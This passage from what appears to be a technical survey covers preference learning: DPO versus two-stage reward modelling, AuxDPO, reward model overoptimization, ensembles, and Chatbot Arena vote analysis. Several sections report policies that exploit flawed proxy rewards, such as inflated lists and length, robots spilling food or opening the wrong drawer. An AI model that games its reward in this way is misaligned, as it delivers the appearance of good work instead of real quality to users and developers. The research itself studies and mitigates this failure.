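A reward model that can give each response its own score learns 1, 2 and 0 from any of these mixes, because a perfect fit is the best fit whatever the weights. The policy's limits matter only in the next stage, when the best available policy is chosen. The base policy is available and has no penalty, so if the reward model is accurate, the chosen policy can't have a lower average reward than the base policy.

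Gopalan and colleagues work out how far the policy moves when optimization is weak. For a single parameter, the result is

$$\theta-\theta_0\approx\beta\,\frac{g}{F},$$

where $\theta_0$ is the base policy's setting, $g$ is the rate at which the average true reward changes with $\theta$, and $F$, called the Fisher information, measures how quickly the KL divergence grows. In the example, $g=(1-2)/3=-1/3$ and $F=2/3$, so $\theta\approx-\beta/2$. With many parameters, $g$ becomes a vector and $F$ a matrix, and the formula describes what is known as a natural gradient step.

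Many different rewards lead to the same small step. Near the base policy, changing $\theta$ moves probability between A and B and leaves C almost unchanged. Raising C's reward therefore doesn't affect $g$, and neither does raising A's and B's by the same amount. Two-stage training can learn these parts of the reward without changing the policy. In DPO they distort $\theta$, because DPO has only that one number to fit all the votes.

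For small reward gaps, the least-squares rule from the section on votes that no score can match gives the DPO solution as

$$\theta=\beta\,\frac{w_{AC}-2w_{AB}-2w_{BC}}{4w_{AB}+w_{AC}+w_{BC}},$$

where the $w$ are the shares of comparisons. With equal shares this is $-\beta/2$, the same as in two-stage training. By our calculation, this holds in general: if both responses in each pair come independently from the base policy, the gaps are small and optimization is weak, DPO and two-stage training with an accurate reward model take the same first step. The reversal in the example needs a comparison distribution that is very different from the base policy, as a reused public dataset may be.

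### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response during training. The offsets can change the reward only in ways that wouldn't affect the first step of two-stage training. The developer uses them to help fit the votes, then discards them.

In the example, A and B share one offset relative to C. That offset absorbs the effect of the votes involving C, which leaves $\theta$ free to match the votes between A and B. AuxDPO reaches $\theta=-0.50$ and an average reward of 1.20 with both tested mixes. The reward is still lower than the 1.42 from two-stage training, because AuxDPO is designed to find the weak-optimization solution and optimization at $\beta=1$ is not weak here.

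The researchers also tested AuxDPO on language models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on either UltraFeedback or part of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and measured how often it answered MMLU-Pro questions correctly. IPO and DPOP are other variants of DPO.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
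| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

After training on UltraFeedback, DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, for example from 38% to 33% in history, where AuxDPO raised it to 47%.

A second test measured how often a model gave the better of two responses the higher score. It covered three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks, and training on either the benchmark itself or UltraFeedback. AuxDPO improved more than DPO in all twelve combinations, though IPO beat it in one that used a small Llama model. When the researchers froze most of a model's parameters, AuxDPO had a significant advantage over DPO, as we would expect if AuxDPO compensates for limited capacity.

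The theorem may not explain these gains. It concerns all possible responses, which far outnumber the model's parameters, but the algorithm has offsets only for responses in the training data. A fully trainable 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than there are training responses, so enforcing the constraint exactly would usually force every offset to zero. The implementation therefore enforces it only approximately, within small batches, and adds a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. The large-model experiments test this looser method, not the one in the proof, so the offsets may help for some other reason, such as absorbing noisy labels. AuxDPO also used nearly three times as much memory as DPO on most of the GPUs.

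### Which of the two models is too small

DPO's dependence on the policy helps if the separate reward model would have been worse. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods with unlimited votes and perfect optimization, judging each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the ideal policy? | Result |
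|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tie, and both reach the ideal policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training wins or ties |
| No | Yes | DPO wins or ties |
| No | No, and both have the same limits | Tie |
| No | No, and one is more limited than the other | Either can win |

One example covers both cases with a possible winner. Responses A and B each have a reward of 1, and C has a reward of 0. The limited model has to score C halfway between A and B.

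Suppose the policy can make C rarer only by favouring A over B or B over A. Raters split evenly between A and B, so either choice makes the fit worse, and DPO leaves A, B and C at a probability of one third each. Two-stage training learns the correct rewards and settles on A or B if optimization is strong enough, which by our calculation means $\beta$ above 3. At $\beta=10$, the policy almost never writes C, and its average reward is nearly 1, compared with 0.67 under DPO.

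If the reward model is restricted instead, its best fit gives all three responses the same score, so two-stage training leaves the policy unchanged. DPO with an unrestricted policy learns to avoid C in this case.

In this example the pairs already come from the base policy, so better sampling of pairs doesn't fix DPO. By our calculation, AuxDPO wouldn't help either. The first-order effect of $\theta$ on the average reward is zero, so AuxDPO's target solution is to leave $\theta$ unchanged. The average reward improves only after a large change in $\theta$.

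Online DPO, which collects new votes on the current policy's responses during training, has mixed results. Shi and colleagues show that, in a version of the example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, it stops at the same poor solution as ordinary DPO, even with a sampling method designed to bring its objective close to the true objective.

Online DPO does better when the rewards are 24, 12 and 0 and both models have the same limit, which also caps how strongly the policy can favour A over B. Ordinary DPO and two-stage training then both earn an average reward of about 15.8 by our calculation, while online DPO reaches about 21.0. Only the votes for B over C conflict with favouring A. Online DPO collects fewer of them as A becomes more common, so the policy can move further towards A.

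Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using another model's scores as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers, and to weaken the reward model, they trained only its last layers. Two-stage training did better than online DPO when the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when the reward model was weak. When both were weak, the methods performed differently, which the researchers attribute to their reward model being too weak. The experiment supports the predictions for the cases where only one model was weak, at a small scale.

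### Which case is more common

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is usually more limited than the reward model, because the policy has a harder function to represent. This holds in their view even though policies are often larger. InstructGPT's largest policy, for example, had about 29 times as many parameters as its reward model.

A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability it gives the first token has to reflect how the rest of the response is likely to turn out. Suppose a response gets a reward of 2 if it cites a source and 0 otherwise, whatever its opening word. The base policy cites a source half of the time after "According" but only 1% of the time after "Well". At $\beta=1$, the ideal policy makes "According" about four times as likely relative to "Well" as the base policy does. The reward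 depends only on whether the response cites a source, but the policy also has to learn how the base policy tends to continue each opening.

This can also make DPO need more comparisons, even if the policy can represent the ideal solution. In a two-token task, Shi and colleagues prove that with $n$ comparisons and $d$ features, of which only $k$ matter to part of the reward, DPO's squared error is at least of order $d/n$. A reward model trained to use few features has an error of at most order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. With 4,096 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, the reward model's bound is lower up to about 200,000 comparisons. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the separate reward model began to outperform the implicit one as the number of comparisons fell.

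Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a policy can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them. Others have suggested that it must learn both, and that this makes implicit rewards less accurate. An implicit reward can score every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$ while the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of at most $e^{\beta\delta}$. With $\beta=1$ and $\delta=2$, a policy that wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts would then do so at most about seven times in a billion.

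They confirmed this with a puzzle in which the solver must find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. An implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model built from the same language model. However, the implicit model's policy never produced a correct route.

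Razin and colleagues find that implicit rewards depend more on the exact words of a response than ordinary reward models' scores do. Training that raises the implicit reward of one answer may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or lower it. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the text, which is often similar for two answers with the same meaning. The researchers trained both types on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The ordinary reward models were usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated test responses. The implicit ones did as well or better on mathematics and code, which differ from the training data in subject.

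The two types of reward model used the same data, loss and language model, so parameter count doesn't explain the difference. A developer choosing between DPO and two-stage training can learn more by comparing the two rewards' accuracy on votes not used in training than by comparing model sizes, especially if the test includes reworded responses and new subjects.

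## Experiments in which the true reward is known

When people label the comparisons, nobody can measure how far an optimized policy falls short on the true reward. Several research groups therefore choose a true reward themselves. They use it to label comparisons, fit a reward model to the labels, optimize a policy against that model, and score the policy with the true reward.

### A gold model in place of human raters

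Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses from the base policy, they labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning.

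The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. In one example, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 draws, a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws it chose an answer about a tornado. The proxy score had gone from 0.23 to 0.90 and the gold score had dropped to −0.34. Single questions are noisy, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the fitted gold scores are

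$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a'-b'\log d),$$

where the base policy scores zero and the four coefficients depend on the proxy. (Gao and colleagues call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$.) They chose the first formula after seeing results up to $N=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$, or 10 nats. The second formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't be right for very weak optimization.

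The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ with a gold score of $a^2/(4b)$. The gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. If $a$ stays the same, halving $b$ doubles the peak score and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs.

Optimizing against larger proxies gave higher gold scores. Both best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. Under reinforcement learning, $a'$ hardly changed and $b'$ shrank as the proxy grew. The size of the policy mattered much less. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one because it started from a higher gold score, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising the gold score, so in this experiment the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao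 and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Heavy-tailed errors could explain the fall, but normally distributed errors that are independent of the gold score could not. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy leaves the region where the proxy learned to recognize good responses, which they compare to the proxy ignoring relevant features. On that reading, $b$ shrinks with proxy size because larger proxies ignore fewer relevant features.

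### How much optimization a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons also helped, but found no clean formula for the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a formula in which the achievable gain with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget $K$ grows like the square root of the smaller of $\log M$ and $K$.

Their theory treats optimization as a search among responses whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a given prompt, each response is a possible answer with probability $p$. The base policy picks among the possible answers independently of their rewards. Two limits follow from these assumptions.

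The first limit on the gain comes from the KL budget. The best of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, and a policy with a budget of $K$ can do roughly as well as picking the best of $e^K$ draws. The gain is therefore at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of these are possible answers to a new prompt. The votes carry no information about any other response. Even a developer who knew the exact reward of every compared response could do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ draws. Together,

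$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this limit. The developer compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, ranks them by wins, and has the policy favour the highest-ranked ones as far as the budget allows. For large $M$ and $K$, the gain is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the limit, even if the votes contain Bradley-Terry noise.

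Under this formula, the limit rises slowly with more data. If $p$ is 1%, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations.

The formula suggests a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and according to Aouad and colleagues a larger one risks overoptimization. Each doubling of the data raises the suggested budget by 0.69 nats, which is about how much the KL of best-of-N increases when $N$ doubles. The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting the first one, because nobody knows $p$ and a tenfold error in it shifts the budget by 2.3 nats.

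The theorem doesn't support the warning against larger budgets. In the proof, the proxy score of a response is its expected gold reward given the votes. Optimizing such a proxy harder can never lower the expected gold reward, so the gain levels off instead of falling. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured requires a proxy that scores some responses too high, and the theory doesn't cover such proxies. A developer still has to measure where the gold reward starts to fall.

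To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons in all. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$N$ reached on 128 new prompts, with $N$ up to 8,192.

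For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A line in $\sqrt M$ explained 80%, and a line in $M$ explained 57%. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted responses by the exponential of the proxy score instead of using best-of-N. They were also similar, with slightly looser fits, when Bradley-Terry noise changed a third of the labels.

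The experiment is convincing evidence that returns diminish at a roughly logarithmic rate, but weaker evidence for the square root. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than the square root. The square root fit clearly better only for the two larger proxies when they were trained on noiseless labels.

The theory also differs from the experiment in treating a vote as informative only about the two responses compared. The experiment's test responses had never appeared in a comparison, so every gain came from generalization, which the theory can represent only through the single number $p$. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit credited to more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts.

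### Too little data or too small a model

As the first section explained, more labels of the same kind reduce sampling error but not the error from misspecification. In that section's length-only model, misspecification adds 0.148 nats per vote, while sampling error adds an average of about 0.005 nats with 100 votes and about 0.00005 with 10,000. For a large network on a realistic dataset, sampling error may well be larger than the error from misspecification.

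Every label in the noiseless experiments comes from a single gold score, so the labels contain no cycles, unlike those in the simulation by Pukdee and colleagues. A large enough proxy could in principle match the labels arbitrarily closely, so any misspecification is due entirely to the proxy's limited capacity.

Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size while holding the data at 90,000 comparisons. This doesn't isolate capacity, because they also found that larger proxies generally improve faster as data are added. A 3-billion-parameter proxy may beat a 3-million-parameter one because it can represent more of the gold score, or because it learns more from the same labels. Separating these explanations would require training each size on increasing amounts of data until its gold score stopped improving, then comparing the final scores.

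Aouad and colleagues come closer to isolating sampling error because they varied the data while holding the proxy's size fixed. They repeated the experiment at three sizes, and the same formula fitted best at each. It accounted for 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy and 97.2% for the largest. Their theory has no term for capacity, and they don't estimate one.

Capacity may have mattered even though the gains kept growing with $M$ for even the smallest proxy, because limited capacity need not produce a plateau. Suppose the gold score is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts with equal variance, and the proxy can represent only one of them. Best-of-N then gains 71% of what it would gain with the full score, at every $N$. The curve has the same shape but a lower slope, so a good fit to $\sqrt{\log M}$ doesn't rule out a large omitted feature.

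Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxy reward models with the same test loss would hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size and training data. They found weak evidence for this, but even if it is true, the remedy for the error still depends on its source.

### Hiding a feature from the reward model

Removing a known feature is a more direct way to study the effect of omitting one. Tien and colleagues did this in a simulated task where a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. The true reward depends partly on where the food ends up. The resulting policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4% when it couldn't. A policy that couldn't see the food still succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the information missing from the reward model.

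The learned reward changed much as the omitted-feature formula predicts. It put more weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, which matters, but also on irrelevant features: a joint angle and some of the robot's movements. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

This is the cleanest evidence in this section that omission alone can ruin a policy. It comes from one task and a small network, and the comparison isn't perfectly stable. In the paper's main experiment, a reward model that could observe the food led to only 60% success, though this is still far above 4%.

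In the main experiment, the reward models received all the relevant inputs and some irrelevant ones. The table shows how often the trained robots succeeded.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 0% | 0.3% | 1% | 97% |

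The reward models trained on the largest dataset predicted 93% to 98% of test comparisons correctly. The reaching robot still folded its arm and spun, because fast movement happened to correlate with slightly higher rewards in the training data. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model had learned that moving further in that direction was better.

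More data clearly helped with feeding but hardly helped with scratching. A larger network hardly helped with scratching either, whereas giving the reward model an explicit input for whether the robot had scratched the itch improved performance dramatically. The positions and forces already contained this information, but the network had failed to combine them, which affects the policy much as if the information were missing.

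The models received less new information than the dataset sizes suggest. The 52,326 comparisons are all the possible pairs of only 324 recorded attempts, so this experiment doesn't show what training on thousands of varied attempts would have achieved.

Making the network larger had a mixed effect. A larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller one's on the training data (a distance of 0.21 against 0.23, where zero means equivalent), but further from it on the situations that the optimized policy reached (0.71 against 0.60). Gao and colleagues found that size helped much more consistently, perhaps because their proxies started from pretrained language models, while Tien and colleagues trained small networks from scratch.

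### Predicting which failure will grow

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that judge a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In the main task, the robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The simulator records which drawer moved, but the reward models don't see this record. Before optimization, the robot succeeded in 17% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14%. The table shows the changes after optimization, in percentage points. Robometer and RoboReward-8B are existing reward models.

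| Reward used for training | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named, although the success rate and the usual accuracy check both looked good. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of those failures were easy to recognize because the robot had achieved little. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

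The covariance formula for moderate optimization explains the result, since weak optimization makes outcomes that score above the policy's average more common. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, so both outcomes should become more common and the rest less common. We calculate from these averages that successes should initially gain 5.5 percentage points per unit of $\beta$ and wrong-drawer failures 4.1. The measured gains were about equal, so the formula predicts the directions correctly but the sizes only roughly.

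Luo and colleagues then used the rule to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube while a decoy cube stood nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks replaced correct ones, and the relevant comparison was between their scores. In one of three arrangements, Robometer gave wrong stacks a higher average score than correct ones, 0.67 against 0.55. The researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase only in that arrangement. The rate of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% there and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

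The rule was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. The check needs 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Its main weakness is that somebody has to define the failure first. The check would have been impossible, for example, if nobody had thought to record which drawer moved.

The repair in the table's last row also starts from a known failure. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its original place and renders the images again. Robometer scores these images instead of the originals, so opening the wrong drawer no longer raises the score. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27.

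The policies behaved similarly on a physical robot, with 120 trials for each kind of training. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8% of trials before optimization, 24% after training on Robometer and 11% after training on the corrected images. The success rate was about the same for both rewards.

Luo and colleagues suspect that Robometer fails to distinguish the drawers because of its training data, though these experiments don't establish the cause. They recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object. If they are right, the problem is the choice of comparisons in the training data, not the size of the model.

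### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

A developer who doesn't know the source of a reward model's errors might train several models and average their rewards, hoping that their mistakes differ. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), single networks gave spuriously high rewards to situations outside their training data, and new agents trained on those rewards sometimes failed. Averaging five networks eliminated these failures in one small simulated environment, because the networks' spurious rewards tended to cancel.

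Reward models for language share more of their errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each into reward models. They used best-of-N to choose summaries and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the base policy. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five from different pretraining runs. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human votes, so it only loosely approximates the true reward and may share some of the errors.

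Even the most varied ensemble of reward models did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking. After reinforcement learning, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and contained more text copied from the original. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All members of the ensemble gave higher rewards to the outputs with these changes.

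Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what averaging can and can't remove. If each of $J$ reward models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the average score has an error with variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

When the correlation between reward models is 0.5, averaging five of them reduces the variance to 60% of a single model's, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it only to 50%. In one test with real reward models, averaging four reduced the variance about as much as one and a half independent models would.

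Disagreement among the models doesn't reveal the error they share either. If some amount $h(y)$ is added to the true quality of each response and subtracted from every model's error, the scores don't change. No calculation on the scores alone can therefore distinguish a group of accurate models from a group that all make the same mistake, so a developer needs outside evidence such as a fact check.

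*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes pessimism as assigning a lower effective reward where the reward model is uncertain. Pessimistic scoring therefore depends on detecting uncertainty. A developer can take the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or subtract a penalty when they disagree. Afrin and Shihab compared such rules on school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five reward models chose among them.

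| How the five scores were used | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 7.5% |
| Average | 10.0% |
| Lowest score | 10.8% |
| Average minus an uncertainty penalty | 10.8% |
| Average weighted by error correlations | 10.8% |
| Perfect choice among the 32 answers | 36.7% |

The differences between the average and the other rules are too small to distinguish from chance. Combining five models improved results by 2.8 percentage points on average compared with using one, but every rule missed most of the available improvement. The language model answered only 3% of the problems correctly per attempt, so the results may not apply to stronger systems.

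If every member of an ensemble omits the same feature, none of these rules corrects the resulting bias. In the earlier example, a reward model has length as its only feature and learns a weight of +0.2, although raters dislike length. Five such models, each trained on its own 10,000 votes, would learn weights that average about +0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Subtracting one standard deviation would still give a longer response a bonus of about 0.18 per unit of length. More votes would make the weights vary less, which would shrink the penalty without correcting the error.

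Another kind of pessimism penalizes unfamiliar responses rather than disagreement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it to best-of-N and proves that it helps in simplified linear and two-layer models, which the paper presents as an aid to intuition, not a realistic account of language. Such a penalty could catch a shared error on strange text. It is less likely to catch the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found, because an answer with a list is familiar and only the policy's habit of including a list half of the time is new.

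### Robust estimation

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, try to make better use of raters' votes when the reward model is misspecified. They train a second, more flexible model to predict votes, then use it to predict how raters would vote on extra pairs of responses drawn from the base policy. They add a term for these predicted votes to the main model's loss and subtract a matching term for predicted votes on the original pairs. If the original pairs also came from the base policy, the two terms cancel on average, leaving a less noisy version of the usual loss.

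They tested the method with a known reward by training a language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which had a maximum of 1, and votes followed the Bradley-Terry model. The policy scored about 0.95 at most settings when the second model was the true voting rule and the base policy was known. It scored between 0.8 and 0.95 when one of the two was wrong, and less than 0.8 when both were. A developer wouldn't have the true voting rule, but a version that used ordinary DPO's estimates as the second model also beat DPO. On real dialogue data, where the true reward is unknown, a GPT model preferred the method's answers to DPO's about 80% of the time.

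These substantial gains come from reducing variance, not from correcting the misspecification. Ye and colleagues prove that their estimate has a lower variance than the usual one and that both approach the same limit, the best fit within the misspecified class. Adding the missing feature to the second model wouldn't change that limit. A reward model whose only input is length would still learn a weight of +0.2, but it would need fewer votes to do so.

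## Observations of real votes, public reward models and deployed assistants

Outside controlled experiments, nobody can measure the true reward. A reward model may favour long or flattering answers because of an omitted feature. For example, a model that doesn't use accuracy gives length the weight that accuracy would have had. But raters may also prefer long answers, in which case the model has learned their preference correctly and a larger model would learn it too.

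Researchers could test whether a bias toward longer answers comes from the reward model or from the votes by changing only the length of an answer and showing both versions to the raters and the reward model. The reward model introduced the bias if it scores the longer version higher and the raters don't prefer it, but if they do, the bias was already in the votes. Most of the evidence from real systems comes from weaker study designs.

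### Cycles in Arena votes

Xing tested whether any set of scores, one per language model, could have produced the votes on Chatbot Arena. The dataset has 57,477 votes on answers from 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the squared log odds unexplained, in the form of cycles. Some would appear by chance, because with about 200 votes per pair the observed win rates are typically off by 3 or 4 percentage points. To find out how much, Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, which has no true cycles. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulations and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them ($p=0.008$).

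No single loop stands out, so the evidence comes from the total. The result held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100 ($p=0.046$ and $0.008$), but weakened to $p=0.06$ when ties counted as half a win for each side. This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence of cycles.

The cycles are small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, close to the 0.0038 that the one-eighth rule predicts. Part of this loss is sampling noise, and Xing's rough estimate of the true misfit is 0.0013 bits.

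This misfit can't come from a dropped feature, because the fit gives every language model its own score. It doesn't have to come from limited attention either, because, as Xing notes, the votes combine many people and prompts, which can create cycles even if each person is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

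The test can't detect the preference for a familiar format described earlier, and it also can't detect a bias that all voters share equally, such as a liking for long answers.

### Why a small misfit can still matter

The misfit is an average over the comparisons people made, whereas a policy can concentrate on whatever scores highest. Suppose one response in 3,000 has a flaw and raters always reject it, but the reward model scores that response 1.1 higher than the others, which all score the same. The model then predicts that the flawed response wins 75% of its comparisons. The loss on each of these comparisons is 2 bits, but they are so rare that they add only 0.0013 bits to the average. With $\beta=7.3$, the flawed response would make up half of the policy's output, at a KL divergence of 3.3 nats from the base policy.

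The fit can also put common responses in the wrong order with just as small a penalty. In the earlier example with three correct majorities, it put the second-best response first even when the votes were nearly tied. Strong enough optimization would move the policy to that response, however small its lead.

These cases are constructed, and the Arena votes don't show that similar ones occur in practice. If near-even votes mean that the responses are nearly equal in quality, choosing the worse one makes little difference. The Arena figure also describes the overall records of 32 language models, whereas a reward model has to score individual answers using a limited set of features, so its misfit could be much larger. Errors that differ from prompt to prompt may also cancel out in the pooled votes.

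### Adjusting the votes for style

The Arena's organizers have tried to separate the style of an answer from its substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the first version, called style control. It adds four features to the Bradley-Terry fit:

$$\text{log odds that A beats B}=r_A-r_B+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4.$$

The $r$ are the language models' scores, and the $z$ are differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each difference is divided by the two answers' total, so 20 extra words matter more when the answers are short. The features are then rescaled to make their weights comparable.

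| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than formatting. Its weight is 0.249. If one unit is a standard deviation, as such scaling usually implies, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's answer wins 56% of the time.

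The table also shows omitted-feature bias in real votes. Leaving out length more than triples the weight on lists and nearly triples the weight on bold text, presumably because longer answers contain more of both. An analyst who recorded only formatting would overestimate how much voters like lists.

Style control moved several models a long way in the ranking, in which models with similar scores can share a place.

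| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

The new ranking may not be closer to true quality. LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational and gives the example that explaining the reasoning step by step may make an answer both longer and better. The weight on length then includes some credit for good reasoning, and style control removes that credit from the scores of models that reason well. The fit therefore shows how votes vary with length, but not whether voters like length itself. LMSYS hoped to test this with randomized trials.

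In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to the analysis, using a language model to classify each chatbot's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Adjusting for tone as well as style lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the rankings and raised Claude 3.7. Including length and formatting reduced the weight on a very positive tone from 0.042 to 0.029, so they account for part of the apparent preference for enthusiasm.

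Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where voters rewarded the chatbot for doing what they had asked. This would mean that whether a negative tone is a fault depends on the prompt, which a single weight for tone can't represent.

A voter bias is easier to identify when the feature cannot be related to quality. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in March 2026 the site began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these chats favoured the model on the left. If the site assigns sides at random, this can only be a voter bias. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. That could be a bias too, but those models' answers may fit the conversation better. Arena added a feature for each effect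 to the Bradley-Terry fit to remove both effects from the ranking.

### Feature imprint

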